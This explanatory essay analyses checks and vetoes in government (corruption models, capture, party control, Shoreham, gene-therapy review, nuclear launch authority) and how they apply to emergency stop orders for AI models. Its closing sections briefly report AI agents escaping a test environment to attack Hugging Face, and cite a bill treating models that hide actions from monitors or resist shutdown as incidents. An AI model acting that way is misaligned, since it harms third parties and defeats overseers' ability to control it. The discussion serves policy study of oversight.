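A single ruler who expects to lose office anyway will raise the full £100 million and keep it. To give him a reason not to, voters must let him take £20 million a year, which is worth £100 million to him in total (20 + 16 + 12.8 and so on). If they allowed him any less, he would do better to take everything and leave.

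Adding a second official makes this worse if each can take money without the other's agreement. Voters have to give both of them a reason not to empty the treasury. Each must get about £16.7 million a year. That income is worth £83.3 million to him, which is the most he could seize after the other had taken his usual share. The voters therefore lose £33.3 million a year instead of £20 million. Persson, Roland and Tabellini call this a "common pool" problem in an earlier working paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*.

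Now suppose that the executive sets taxes but cannot spend the revenue, and the legislature spends the revenue but cannot raise any. The legislators could still steal a whole year's revenue, but the executive would get none of it. He wants to keep his job and gains nothing by raising more than the voters will accept, so he raises £50 million. Of this, £40 million pays for services and £10 million goes to the legislators, so the voters lose half as much as they would under undivided control. The legislators settle for £10 million a year because it is worth £50 million to them, as much as they could steal at once.

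This result depends on the executive and the legislators not trusting each other. If they could agree to split the proceeds, the executive would raise £100 million, and the voters would again have to let them keep £20 million a year. Once he has raised the money, the legislators have an incentive to break the agreement, but they might keep it if they belong to the same party or family as him.

Conflicting interests also help voters find out what officials know. A single ruler who spends £40 million on services can claim they cost £60 million. A second body that knows the true cost, and would get none of the extra £20 million, has no reason to support the lie.

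The simplified model leaves out decisions that need to change quickly. Forteza and Pereyra (2017) argue that voters may accept weaker checks, and some theft, if they believe the checks are blocking necessary reforms. They describe several Latin American presidents, some for market reforms and some against, who won popular support for loosening checks on this ground.

### Buying one body or two

Officials can also take money or favours from the companies they regulate. Economists call a regulator captured when it serves a company's interests instead of the public's. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort asked in 1999 whether dividing a regulator makes capture more expensive. In their model, regulators learn facts that a company would pay to hide, so the public must reward them at least as well for reporting those facts as the company would for hiding them. If two regulators each know only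 part of the truth, neither can sell the company complete silence, as a single regulator who knew everything could, and each must bargain without knowing what the other has found.

Suppose that hiding two facts is worth £10 million to a company, but hiding only one is worth £3 million because the other reveals most of the truth. A single regulator who knows both facts needs a reward of about £10 million to stay honest. Two regulators who know one fact each need only £3 million each, as long as each expects the other to report. But if the company can be sure of bribing both, it will pay a little over £6 million to hide facts worth £10 million to it, so the rewards must again total about £10 million. Laffont and Martimort also found that separation can be costly when regulators are honest, so the case for it depends on how likely capture is.

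A concurrence rule makes it harder for a company to get a bad approval, but easier for a rival to get a bad refusal. Suppose an outsider has a 10% chance of winning over any one body, whether through bribery, lobbying or the promise of a job. If the two bodies' responses are independent, the company's chance of getting a bad approval falls from 10% to 1% when both must agree. The rival's chance of getting a bad refusal rises from 10% to 19%, because either body can refuse alone. The rival can also concentrate on the body that is easier to influence, while the company has to win over both.

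Companies with good projects can also suffer more from two corrupt bodies than from one. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1993 that officials who separately sell permits for the same project tend to charge more in total than a single official would, because each ignores how much his price reduces the other's income. If 100 projects have values spread evenly between zero and £1 million, a single corrupt official earns the most by charging £500,000, and 50 projects go ahead. Two officials who set their prices separately each charge about £333,000, and only 33 projects go ahead.

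Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron found something similar in Aceh, Indonesia, where soldiers and police demanded money from truck drivers at checkpoints. Each officer could stop a truck, so each in effect held a veto. Surveyors travelled with drivers on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments. After the government withdrew troops and police from the province, officers at the remaining checkpoints charged more, but not enough to make up for the checkpoints that had gone.

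A check that limits what officials can take may even make them cheaper to bribe. In the tax example, the single ruler's future in office is worth £80 million to him, while the legislators' is worth £40 million to them. If a company wants a favour that would lead to everyone involved losing their jobs, bribing both bodies costs less than bribing the single ruler if the executive values his own job at less than £40 million. Decent salaries and the threat of prison therefore matter more when two bodies share control.

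### Whom voters can blame

The Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) repeats an old objection to shared power. In *Federalist No. 70*, Alexander Hamilton wrote that having several people in charge of the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". When two bodies must both approve a project, each can blame the other if it goes wrong, or claim that it wanted to act if nothing happens.

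Some evidence supports Hamilton's view. In 1993, G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten compared elections in 19 industrialised democracies and found that voters punished governments for a poor economy more reliably where it was clear who was responsible. A coalition government, or a second chamber controlled by the opposition, weakened the link between the economy and the vote.

But voters can also learn from a second body's agreement. Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, compare a president who decides alone with one who needs Congress's assent and one who may choose whether to ask for it. Voters in their model worry that a president may favour a policy out of bias. They can guard against this by, for example, punishing failure more than they reward success, but this also discourages good policies. They rely on it less when there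 are internal checks on the president. Stephenson and Nzelibe therefore find that adding a veto holder need not make policy change less likely, because the president, though facing another obstacle, may have less to fear from voters.

Voters can draw such conclusions only if they know what each body did. A law can help by requiring both bodies to publish their votes and reasons. Voters learn much less from a joint statement with two signatures, especially if one signatory privately objected.

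### When one party controls both branches

Two formally separate offices may still share the same interests. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that Madison was wrong to expect politicians to be loyal to their own branch of government. Members of Congress usually share the goals of a president from their own party, and their re-election may depend on the president's success, so they have little reason to defend Congress against the president. Levinson and Pildes concluded that the two branches compete when different parties control them and tend to cooperate when the same party controls both.

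Some evidence suggests that party control matters less than this. David Mayhew counted major US laws and high-profile congressional investigations from 1946 to 1990, and found that both were about as common under unified as under divided government. But Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz reported in 2008 that Congress investigated the executive more under divided government, particularly when the majority party in Congress was united. Both parties were deeply split for many of the years Mayhew studied, which may be why party control made so little difference in his counts.

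Members of the president's party can still use a veto. In July 2017, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, three Republican senators joined the Democrats to defeat a partial repeal of the Affordable Care Act by 51 votes to 49. Sharing a party makes refusal less likely, and the size of the effect depends on how severely party leaders can punish dissenters.

That is also why a constitution that separates powers more does not always provide more checks. Robinson and Torvik assume in *Endogenous Presidentialism* that presidents have more power over their own coalition than prime ministers do. Under that assumption, a prime minister may face more resistance from allies than a president does, even though the prime minister formally belongs to the same branch as the legislature.

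### When one person can dismiss both

The EPA must concur in the Interior Department's coal-waste rules, but the president can dismiss the heads of both. The EPA's veto can still work well when the Interior Department has overlooked a risk to rivers, but the two agencies may effectively hold a single veto if the president wants the rule and cares enough to intervene. The same problem arises with the agencies in the 2026 US review of AI models.

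Dismissing an official takes time and can hurt a president politically. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening, but the public outcry soon forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. Most presidents would probably avoid such a fight over an ordinary regulation, so agency heads have some freedom on matters that the president does not follow closely.

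Congress had long tried to give some officials more protection from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By law, the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued over her dismissal.

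On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the protection was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can answer for its use only if he can dismiss those who exercise it. He contrasted this with the early American states, where most governors could act only with their council's consent. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor replied that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and that early opinions about it varied much more than the majority admitted.

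The ruling decides only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. It lists the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow, because the Court found that the administration had failed to let the governor argue her case. Congress cannot count on the same exception for a new AI regulator, which would have no history comparable to the Federal Reserve's.

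Congress can still control how a commission votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. These rules work best together. Suppose a five-member commission may have no more than three members from one party and needs four votes to act. If the president dismisses both minority members, the remaining three cannot approve anything. If the law instead required the votes of four-fifths of the members then in office, those three could act alone.

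A serious drawback of the stricter rule is that a president who dislikes the commission can paralyse it by dismissing members and leaving their seats empty. The rule therefore protects against approvals that the president wants, but not against refusals or inaction. A president could also nominate a compliant member of the other party, although the Senate would have to confirm the choice.

### Why one house of Congress cannot hold the veto

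The president cannot dismiss members of Congress, so Congress might seem a natural place for a second veto. It once gave itself many such vetoes. One law let either house overturn a decision to suspend a deportation. In 1974, an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. In 1975, the House of Representatives overturned that suspension and five others.

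In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the House could not use a resolution of its own to overturn the Attorney General's decision to suspend Chadha's deportation. The resolution changed Chadha's legal rights, so it was legislation, which under the Constitution must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. In his dissent, Justice White noted that nearly 200 statutes contained similar vetoes. He thought Congress needed them to control the powers it had given to agencies.

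Congress can get a similar result by passing a law under which an agency's decision takes effect only if both houses approve it by joint resolution and the president signs the resolution. Either house can then block the decision by doing nothing. Congress adopted this arrangement in 1984 for presidential plans to reorganise agencies. It would be impractical for decisions as common as the one in Chadha's case, because Congress would have to legislate on each one.

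Informal vetoes also survived. Louis Fisher of the Congressional Research Service reported in 2005 that Congress had enacted more than 400 new legislative vetoes since *Chadha*, many of which required an agency to get a committee's approval before moving money. A court would probably not have enforced them, but agencies often complied because the same committees would decide their next budget.

### A test of independence

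A reader can judge a second body's independence by asking who appoints its members, who can dismiss them, who controls its budget, where it gets its information, and what it loses from each kind of error. The table applies these questions to the EPA's say over coal-waste rules and the European Parliament's right of consent over laws the Council of the EU wants to pass.

| Question | EPA and the Interior Department | European Parliament and the Council |
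|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The president nominates both heads and the Senate confirms them | Voters elect the Parliament; national governments send ministers to the Council |
| Who can dismiss? | The president can dismiss both heads | Neither body can dismiss the other's members |
| Who controls the budget? | Congress funds both, after the president proposes amounts | The Parliament and the Council adopt the EU budget together |
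| Where does the information come from? | Interior writes the draft; EPA has its own scientists | Both rely heavily on the European Commission, but the Parliament can hold its own hearings |
| What does each lose from an error? | EPA answers for pollution; Interior also answers for lost mining | Members of the Parliament face European elections; ministers answer to voters or parliaments at home |

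The EPA has its own information and would lose different things than the Interior Department would from a bad decision, but the president can dismiss its administrator. It is therefore better placed to catch the department's mistakes than to resist the president. The Parliament is more independent of the Council, but the same faulty estimate from the Commission can still mislead both.

A body can pass the first four parts of the test and still be a poor choice because it cares about only one kind of error. Suppose a bad approval harms the public ten times as much as a good one benefits it. The public then gains on average from approving any proposal with less than about a 9% chance of being bad. A company that receives all the benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm will go ahead at any risk below 33%. An agency that the press blames for every accident, and nobody thanks for a useful product,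 may act as if a bad approval were 100 times as harmful as a good one is beneficial, and so refuse anything with more than a 1% chance of being bad.

Requiring the agency's concurrence stops proposals with risks between 9% and 33%, which the company would wrongly have pursued, but also those with risks between 1% and 9%, which the public would have wanted. If most proposals fall in the lower range, the agency's veto may do more harm than good, however independent the agency is. Lawmakers could bring its standard closer to the public's by holding the agency accountable for the benefits lost through its refusals as well as for accidents.

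## How veto points produce deadlock

Two veto holders that want different things may be unable to agree on any change, because a change can pass only if every veto holder prefers it to the present state. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, built a theory on this possibility to compare countries by their capacity to change policy. He called veto holders "veto players". Some are institutions, such as a president or a second chamber, and others are parties, such as a small coalition partner that can bring down the government.

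For example, two bodies might both have to approve any change to a safety rule whose strictness runs from 0 to 10 and is now set at 3. Each wants the rule as close as possible to the level it prefers. The first prefers 7, so it would accept any stricter rule. If the second prefers 2, it would accept only rules between 1 and 3, so no change can pass. If the second prefers 4, it would accept rules between 3 and 5, and any rule in that range can replace the present one.

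A third veto holder whose favourite is 3.5 would accept nothing above 4, which halves the range. One whose favourite is 5 would accept anything up to 7, so adding that holder would not change the range. Extra veto holders can therefore narrow the range but never widen it. The distance between veto holders' favourites also matters. On a single scale like this one, nobody can change a rule that lies between two of these favourites, so favourites of 4 and 7 lock in every rule from 4 to 7. Moving the lower favourite to 2 would also lock in the rules from 2 to 4.

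### The advantage of making the proposal

The theory gives the range of rules that could pass, but which of them does pass depends partly on who makes the proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses a proposer who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, such as officials who put a budget to local voters. If the two bodies' favourite rules are 7 and 4 and the status quo is 3, the stricter body will offer a rule just below 5, and the more lenient body will accept because it slightly prefers this to 3. If the more lenient body makes the offer, it will choose 4.

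A veto holder that dislikes the default is in a weak position, even though nobody can force it to agree. If the present rule, which is the default, were 1 instead of 3, the stricter body could get almost 7, because the other body would accept anything closer to 4 than 1 is.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a proposer who can make a series of proposals to a legislature gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default, for example when legislators are dividing up money. A body with a veto over every step is safer because it can refuse each proposal and keep the default.

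Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, stressed that the take-it-or-leave-it model rests on restrictive assumptions. The simplest version assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the other side will accept. If the stricter body wrongly believes that the other body's favourite is 5, it will offer almost 7. The other body will refuse, and the rule will stay at 3 even though both would have preferred 4 to 3.

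### Disagreement, bargaining and backlogs

People use the word "deadlock" for delays with different causes. One cause is real disagreement, where no option is better than the status quo for every veto holder. More time will not help in that case unless new evidence changes what someone wants or the parties find something else to trade.

A body may also delay as a bargaining tactic. If its favourite rule is 4, it gains almost nothing by accepting a rule just below 5, so it may refuse and wait for a better offer. This tactic works best for the side that loses less by waiting.

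A reviewer who has no objection may still delay a decision because she lacks staff. If 12 files arrive every month and she can finish ten, 24 are waiting after a year. A new file will then wait more than two months, even if she would approve every one. A large gene-therapy trial planned for nine countries was supposed to get approval within 180 days in each. Some countries took three months, but the Czech Republic took 14 months, and the trial never went ahead there because the country lacked people with the expertise to review it.

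An applicant can often find out why the second body has not agreed by asking what change would win its agreement. A body with a fundamental objection will say that no change would. One that is bargaining will name a concession, though it may ask for more than it would accept. An understaffed office will be unable to answer because it has not read the application.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

In 1973, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) began building a nuclear plant at Shoreham, 55 miles from New York City. Westfair Online puts the original price at about $70 million, for a much smaller plant. According to News 12's *Power of the People*, the estimate had passed $1 billion by 1980.

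After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Congress made an adequate emergency plan a condition of any new licence to operate a nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which grants the licences, wrote 16 planning standards that assumed close cooperation between the company and the state and local governments. A company could hardly meet the standards without those governments, so they could keep a plant shut by refusing to take part in the planning. This gave them a veto that neither Congress nor the commission had intended.

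Suffolk County had cooperated with LILCO for years and spent about $600,000 on expert studies. In 1983, its legislature resolved that no plan could protect residents and ended the county's planning. New York State also refused to take part. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), officials argued that they could not evacuate Long Island because it has water on three sides and heavy traffic.

A federal court ruled that the county could lawfully refuse to take part (Environmental Law Reporter, *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of*, 1985). The county then made it a crime to play the part of its officials in an emergency test that its legislature disapproved of. A second ruling, summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter (1986), struck down that law, so the county could not stop LILCO from trying to manage without its help.

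In October 1987, the commission changed its rule to let a company without local cooperation rely on its own emergency plan (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1988). The company had to show that the governments' refusal to cooperate was the main reason it had not met the standards, that it had made a sustained, good-faith effort to get their cooperation, and that its plan gave reasonable assurance of protecting the public. Licensing judges could presume that, in a real emergency, officials would do their best and generally follow the company's plan. A government could rebut that presumption by, for example, offering an adequate plan of its own, but simply stating that it would not help was no longer enough.

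The commission acknowledged that a local government's refusal to cooperate could still block a plant indirectly, if the company's plan was inadequate without local help. But the commission would now decide whether the missing cooperation mattered, which left local governments with something close to a consultative role instead of a veto.

The state's efforts to close Shoreham accelerated after the rule change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning about defaults would predict this. Inaction had kept the plant shut, so the state had little reason to pay for closing it. The rule change gave the state a strong reason, because inaction might now let the plant open. In May 1988, the state agreed to buy the $5.3 billion plant from LILCO for $1 and let the company raise its rates by 5% a year for at least three years and perhaps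 as many as ten.

They made a new agreement in early 1989. In April, the commission approved a full-power licence while the $1 sale was still awaiting a vote, as the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* reported. The plant never supplied electricity commercially. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* gives a construction period of 22 years and an estimated decommissioning cost of nearly $1 billion.

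The cost estimate had risen more than tenfold before the county withdrew, so the veto did not cause the overruns. But it came late in construction, when LILCO could no longer save most of the money by stopping. Asking the county to commit before construction began would have been far cheaper, whatever it decided, although few people thought evacuation so important before Three Mile Island.

No emergency plan could have satisfied both sides, so they settled by bringing electricity prices into the negotiation, and LILCO's customers paid for the settlement. It is impossible to know whether the county prevented a disaster or wasted a safe plant, because the plant never ran long enough to test either view.

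### Two approvals for gene-transfer trials

Gene-transfer trials put new genetic material into patients. Many US researchers once needed two federal approvals for them, one from the FDA and one from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH relied on an advisory committee it had set up in 1974, when the FDA had little experience with the technology. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), the NIH requirement covered every institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research. In 1980, before any American trial had gone through this process, a US investigator avoided the committee by running an experiment in Italy and Israel. NIH later barred him from its funding.

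The first trial to win approval took a long time to start. Rosenberg (2021), in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, recalls that the NIH director rejected a split vote by the committee, which later approved the trial by 13 votes to none. A lawsuit delayed the trial further, and the first patient received treatment in May 1989. The researchers also caused some of the delay, because they feared that handing over safety data would make it harder to publish.

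In the early 1990s, trial applications multiplied, and many were alike. Hospital and university committees were reviewing the same trials as the FDA and NIH, and the NIH process came under strain. In 1995, the agencies agreed that the FDA would take the lead and NIH would publicly review only novel trials. The next year, NIH proposed abolishing its committee. After public resistance, it kept the committee but ended its role in approving individual trials. Researchers still had to submit their plans but no longer had to follow the committee's advice. The share of trials that the committee discussed in public fell from 100% in 1992 to 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012.

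There is little evidence about what the second review caught. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) describes three trials that the committee picked for public discussion when it could only advise. In one, researchers planned to inject a modified virus into the veins of people with brain tumours. The committee was concerned because a patient in a related study had developed a cough, a fever and a partly collapsed lung, with large amounts of the virus in the blood. The trial plan and consent form hardly compared the risks of injecting into a vein with those of injecting into the tumour. The committee's review was useful here, but the FDA might have found the same problems.

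In 1999, after NIH had given up its veto, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found conflicts of interest, gaps in the consent documents, unapproved changes to the trial and poor reporting of harmful effects. A second approver might have caught the gaps in the documents, but could not have caught changes the researchers made after approval or harmful effects they failed to report.

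NIH and the FDA responded by coordinating their monitoring. From 2001, researchers used the same forms to report harmful effects to both agencies, and a shared database opened in 2004. BIO, an industry association, had objected that NIH was duplicating the FDA's work. But many researchers had been sending reports only to the FDA, so the shared system also gave NIH reports it had been missing.

*New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reported the Institute of Medicine's conclusion that most NIH reviews of individual trials no longer added any benefit and might be holding back research. The Institute wanted NIH to review a trial only if other bodies could not do so adequately and the trial involved an unusual risk, such as a gene delivery method untested in humans. The NIH committee's public discussions and its comparison of harmful effects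 across trials were still valuable, but neither required a veto. NIH stopped reviewing individual trials in 2019.

### Ways out of deadlock

Some remedies for deadlock leave the veto in place, while others turn it into consultation.

| Remedy | Can the second body still block the decision? | What it can help with |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Yes | Delay used as a bargaining tool |
| Approval by silence | Yes, if it objects in time | Bargaining by delay; backlogs, at the risk of unread approvals |
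| Refusal by silence | Yes, without having to answer | Backlogs, at the risk of unread refusals |
| Escalation to a superior | Only if the superior agrees with it | Real disagreement |
| Override by a larger majority | Only if enough members support it | Real disagreement |
| Single joint file | Yes | Backlogs and duplicated work |

A deadline can make bargainers reveal what they will accept. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, set a midnight deadline for the first Shoreham deal, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the announcement came 95 minutes late. But a deadline cannot create an option that both sides prefer to the status quo. An understaffed office will also miss a deadline if nothing happens when it expires, as the Czech reviewers did.

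Missing a deadline has a consequence when silence counts as approval. The FDA has 30 days to object to a proposed trial of a new drug, and if it does nothing, the trial may begin. The agency can also put a trial on hold while it obtains more data, so it does not have to approve hastily to avoid a final rejection. Under the same rule, the reviewer who receives 12 files a month and can finish ten would let two a month through unread, so hiring an assistant would be a better remedy.

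Treating silence as refusal prevents applications from being approved unread, but it lets a veto holder block a decision without giving reasons. Before 1987, Suffolk County could obstruct Shoreham's licence without proving to the commission that evacuation was impossible. The new presumption gave the county a reason to submit evidence. Lawmakers could create a similar incentive, while weakening the veto less, by making a refusal valid only if it is in writing and answers the applicant's case.

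Escalating a real disagreement to a superior can settle it, but if the superior is free to decide either way, the two bodies are only advising. Such a superior may still refuse approval. In 1978, Congress created a committee of senior officials that can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act if five of its seven members agree. In January 1979, the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter, because it concluded that the dam was not worth completing even though it was nearly finished. Congress exempted the dam by law later that year.

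An override keeps the veto but limits it to decisions on which opinion is divided. In the example with favourites of 2 and 7, suppose a nine-member council can override the more lenient body with six votes. If the sixth-strictest member's favourite is 3.5, any rule between 3 and 4 can now pass. As with refusals, the number of overrides can understate the effect of the power. By the start of 2025, the US Congress had overridden only 112 of about 1,500 regular presidential vetoes, but presidents sometimes sign or renegotiate a bill because they expect an override.

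Having reviewers share one file saves work without affecting anyone's veto. The Institute of Medicine recommended that NIH use the application researchers already send to the FDA instead of requiring separate paperwork. People in drug development said that a similar simplification in Britain had made reviews more efficient without affecting patient safety, though they had a stake in that conclusion. But if the shared file leaves something out, all the reviewers relying on it lack that information.

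### When blocking is the purpose

Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto in *Federalist No. 73* by arguing that preventing bad laws was worth the loss of a few good ones. His argument is strongest when a bad approval is irreversible, because the parties can usually reconsider a refusal.

A product might have a 90% chance of bringing £100 million in benefits and a 10% chance of causing £500 million in harm. Approving it now would be worth £40 million on average. If the veto holders deadlock for a year, the possible benefit falls to £95 million, but tests might show in that time whether the product is harmful. If they do, approving it only if it is safe would be worth £85.5 million on average, more than twice as much.

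The deadlock is worthwhile in this example only because the approval is irreversible. If officials could approve the product now and withdraw it after £20 million of harm, immediate approval would be worth £88 million. Publishing an AI model's weights is closer to the irreversible case.

The year also has to produce evidence. If the two bodies only repeat their positions and then approve the product, its average value falls to £35.5 million. A rule meant to give the two bodies more time should therefore make someone responsible for running the tests that could settle their disagreement.

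Refusals can also do irreversible harm. A patient who dies while two agencies argue about a gene therapy is not helped by its later approval. A veto also protects whatever is already in place, including past mistakes. If two bodies favour rules at 2 and 7 and the current rule is at 6, the stricter body, which favours 7, can block any move to relax it, however badly the rule is working. For the same reason, if two bodies deadlock over whether to stop a dangerous AI model, the model keeps running.

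## Emergency orders: one official or several

Requiring two officials to agree helps keep a dangerous AI model off the market, but it also makes a model already in use harder to stop. Anyone who fears a dangerous model more than the loss of a useful one should therefore prefer a rule that requires two officials to approve a model's release but only one to stop its use.

To see how large the difference can be, suppose the reviewers from the release example now watch 100 models already in use, of which 10 are dangerous. Each reviewer recognises 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly judges 5% of the harmless ones to be dangerous, and their errors are independent.

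| Who can stop a model | Dangerous models left running (of 10) | Harmless models stopped (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Two officials, only together | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Two officials, either alone | 0.4 | 8.8 |

The last row has the same numbers as a rule requiring both reviewers to approve a release, because in each case a model is available only if neither reviewer objects. If a government requires two signatures for stop orders as well as releases, one reviewer can block a release but can't stop a model alone once it has been released.

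Some dangerous systems already need more people to start than to stop. A US missile launch centre can cancel a launch that only one other centre has commanded, and an operator at a nuclear power plant can shut down the reactor without waiting for a manager.

### The harm a lone stopper can do

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. A sudden order to stop a widely used AI model could do similar damage, even if the model was working properly.

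In the example, letting a second official stop models without anyone else's agreement catches 1.6 more dangerous models but halts 4.3 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if leaving a dangerous model running is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as halting a harmless one. This condition probably holds for a model with a few hundred testers, but it is less certain for one that hospitals use to decide which patients to see first.

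Emergency orders that restrict a model without shutting it down do less harm if they are mistaken. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, the government would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one capability, or move the services that depend on it to an earlier version. An official with these options needs less certainty to act than one who can only shut everything down.

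A lone official might also act from malice. She could stop a model to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor, or she could threaten to stop it to win concessions. If several officials can each stop a model on their own, a competitor needs to win over only one of them.

One official's emergency power to stop a model can also become a permanent veto. If restarting the model counts as a new release that both officials must approve, the one who stopped it can keep it off the market indefinitely by withholding her approval.

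An official acting alone may also be too timid. She would bear all the blame for halting a harmless model, and the disaster she fears may never happen even if she does nothing. Requiring a second signature might give her courage, but it would also let a timid colleague block the order. She could get much of the same reassurance by asking for advice.

### The president and nuclear weapons

The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Officers confirm the president's identity with codes, but the Secretary of Defense has no veto. Since nobody can undo a launch, the case for requiring a second approval seems very strong.

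The usual defence of sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine would take less. After the military detected and assessed an attack, the president might have only a few minutes to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them. If a second official had to concur, an enemy could prevent that launch by killing the official or cutting off communications.

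That argument is much weaker when no attack is under way. At a Senate hearing in 2017, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished cases where the military wakes the president from cases where the president wakes the military. In the second case, there is usually time to ask someone else. Even during an attack, US submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate later.

Most proposals for a second consent therefore cover only first use, meaning a nuclear strike before an enemy has used nuclear weapons. In 2016, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to bar a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested a quicker check, in which the Secretary of Defense would certify that the order was valid and the Attorney General would certify that it was legal.

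Opponents reply that the threat of first use protects allies. North Korea, for example, might be more willing to invade South Korea with conventional forces if it expected Congress to refuse. This objection is stronger against the Markey–Lieu bill than against the Betts–Waxman proposal, because an invader might well count on Congress to be slow but could hardly count on two cabinet members to refuse.

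But the president can dismiss both cabinet members. Congress is much more independent, but it normally debates in public and might need days. Requiring a second consent means giving up some speed or some independence, and lawmakers could reasonably choose differently for a surprise attack than for a planned first strike.

Officials have sometimes tried to make their own consent a second requirement for emergency orders. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. He had no legal power to make a launch depend on his agreement.

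Lieu also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let one official shut down an AI model. He can consistently support both bills because disagreement would prevent a first strike, but could keep a dangerous model running if a shutdown required more than one official to agree.

### Three agencies in one weekend

Requiring several approvals in an emergency does not always cause a fatal delay. On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and they tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day. Most of the bank's deposits were above the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insurance limit of $250,000.

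US law normally requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund, which can mean losses for uninsured depositors. An exception for risks to the whole financial system needs the support of two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board. The Treasury Secretary must then agree, after consulting the president.

All three had agreed by Sunday evening, and they announced that depositors at Silicon Valley Bank would have access to all their money on Monday. The same applied to depositors at Signature Bank, which New York had closed that day. The FDIC later estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits cost about $16 billion, which it recovered through a charge on other banks.

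Agreement was easier because the law had named the people who had to agree and the question they had to answer. They also all feared a wider run on banks if they didn't act before business resumed on Monday, which gave them a deadline. None of this proves that they decided correctly, and critics argued that the rescue would encourage large depositors to be careless. A single success also can't show how often three agencies would agree in time.

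California's banking regulator had already closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday without needing their consent. Several bodies then had to agree before the government made an expensive commitment to the bank's customers.

A weekend also gives officials less time with AI than with banks, because AI systems keep running while banks are closed. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, about as long as the bank negotiations. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In that case, getting a second signature on a stop order would have taken less time than finding out which model to stop.

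### What the AI proposals would allow

The main US proposals would let one official stop a model without another's consent, but they differ in what must happen before and after the order.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue emergency orders "in consultation with" the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could block an order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail.

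*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and to the Commerce Department's awkward use of an export law against Anthropic's models in June. The bill fits neither case perfectly. The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident", not on the basis of a dangerous capability that had yet to cause one. The definition also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, although the government could argue that the test ended once the agents escaped their controlled environment.

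The threshold is otherwise fairly low. A model that hides what it is doing from a monitoring system or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction can count as an incident, even if nobody is hurt.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also from July, would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but Section 8 expressly denies the Under Secretary a veto. The consultation would add little independence because the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary.

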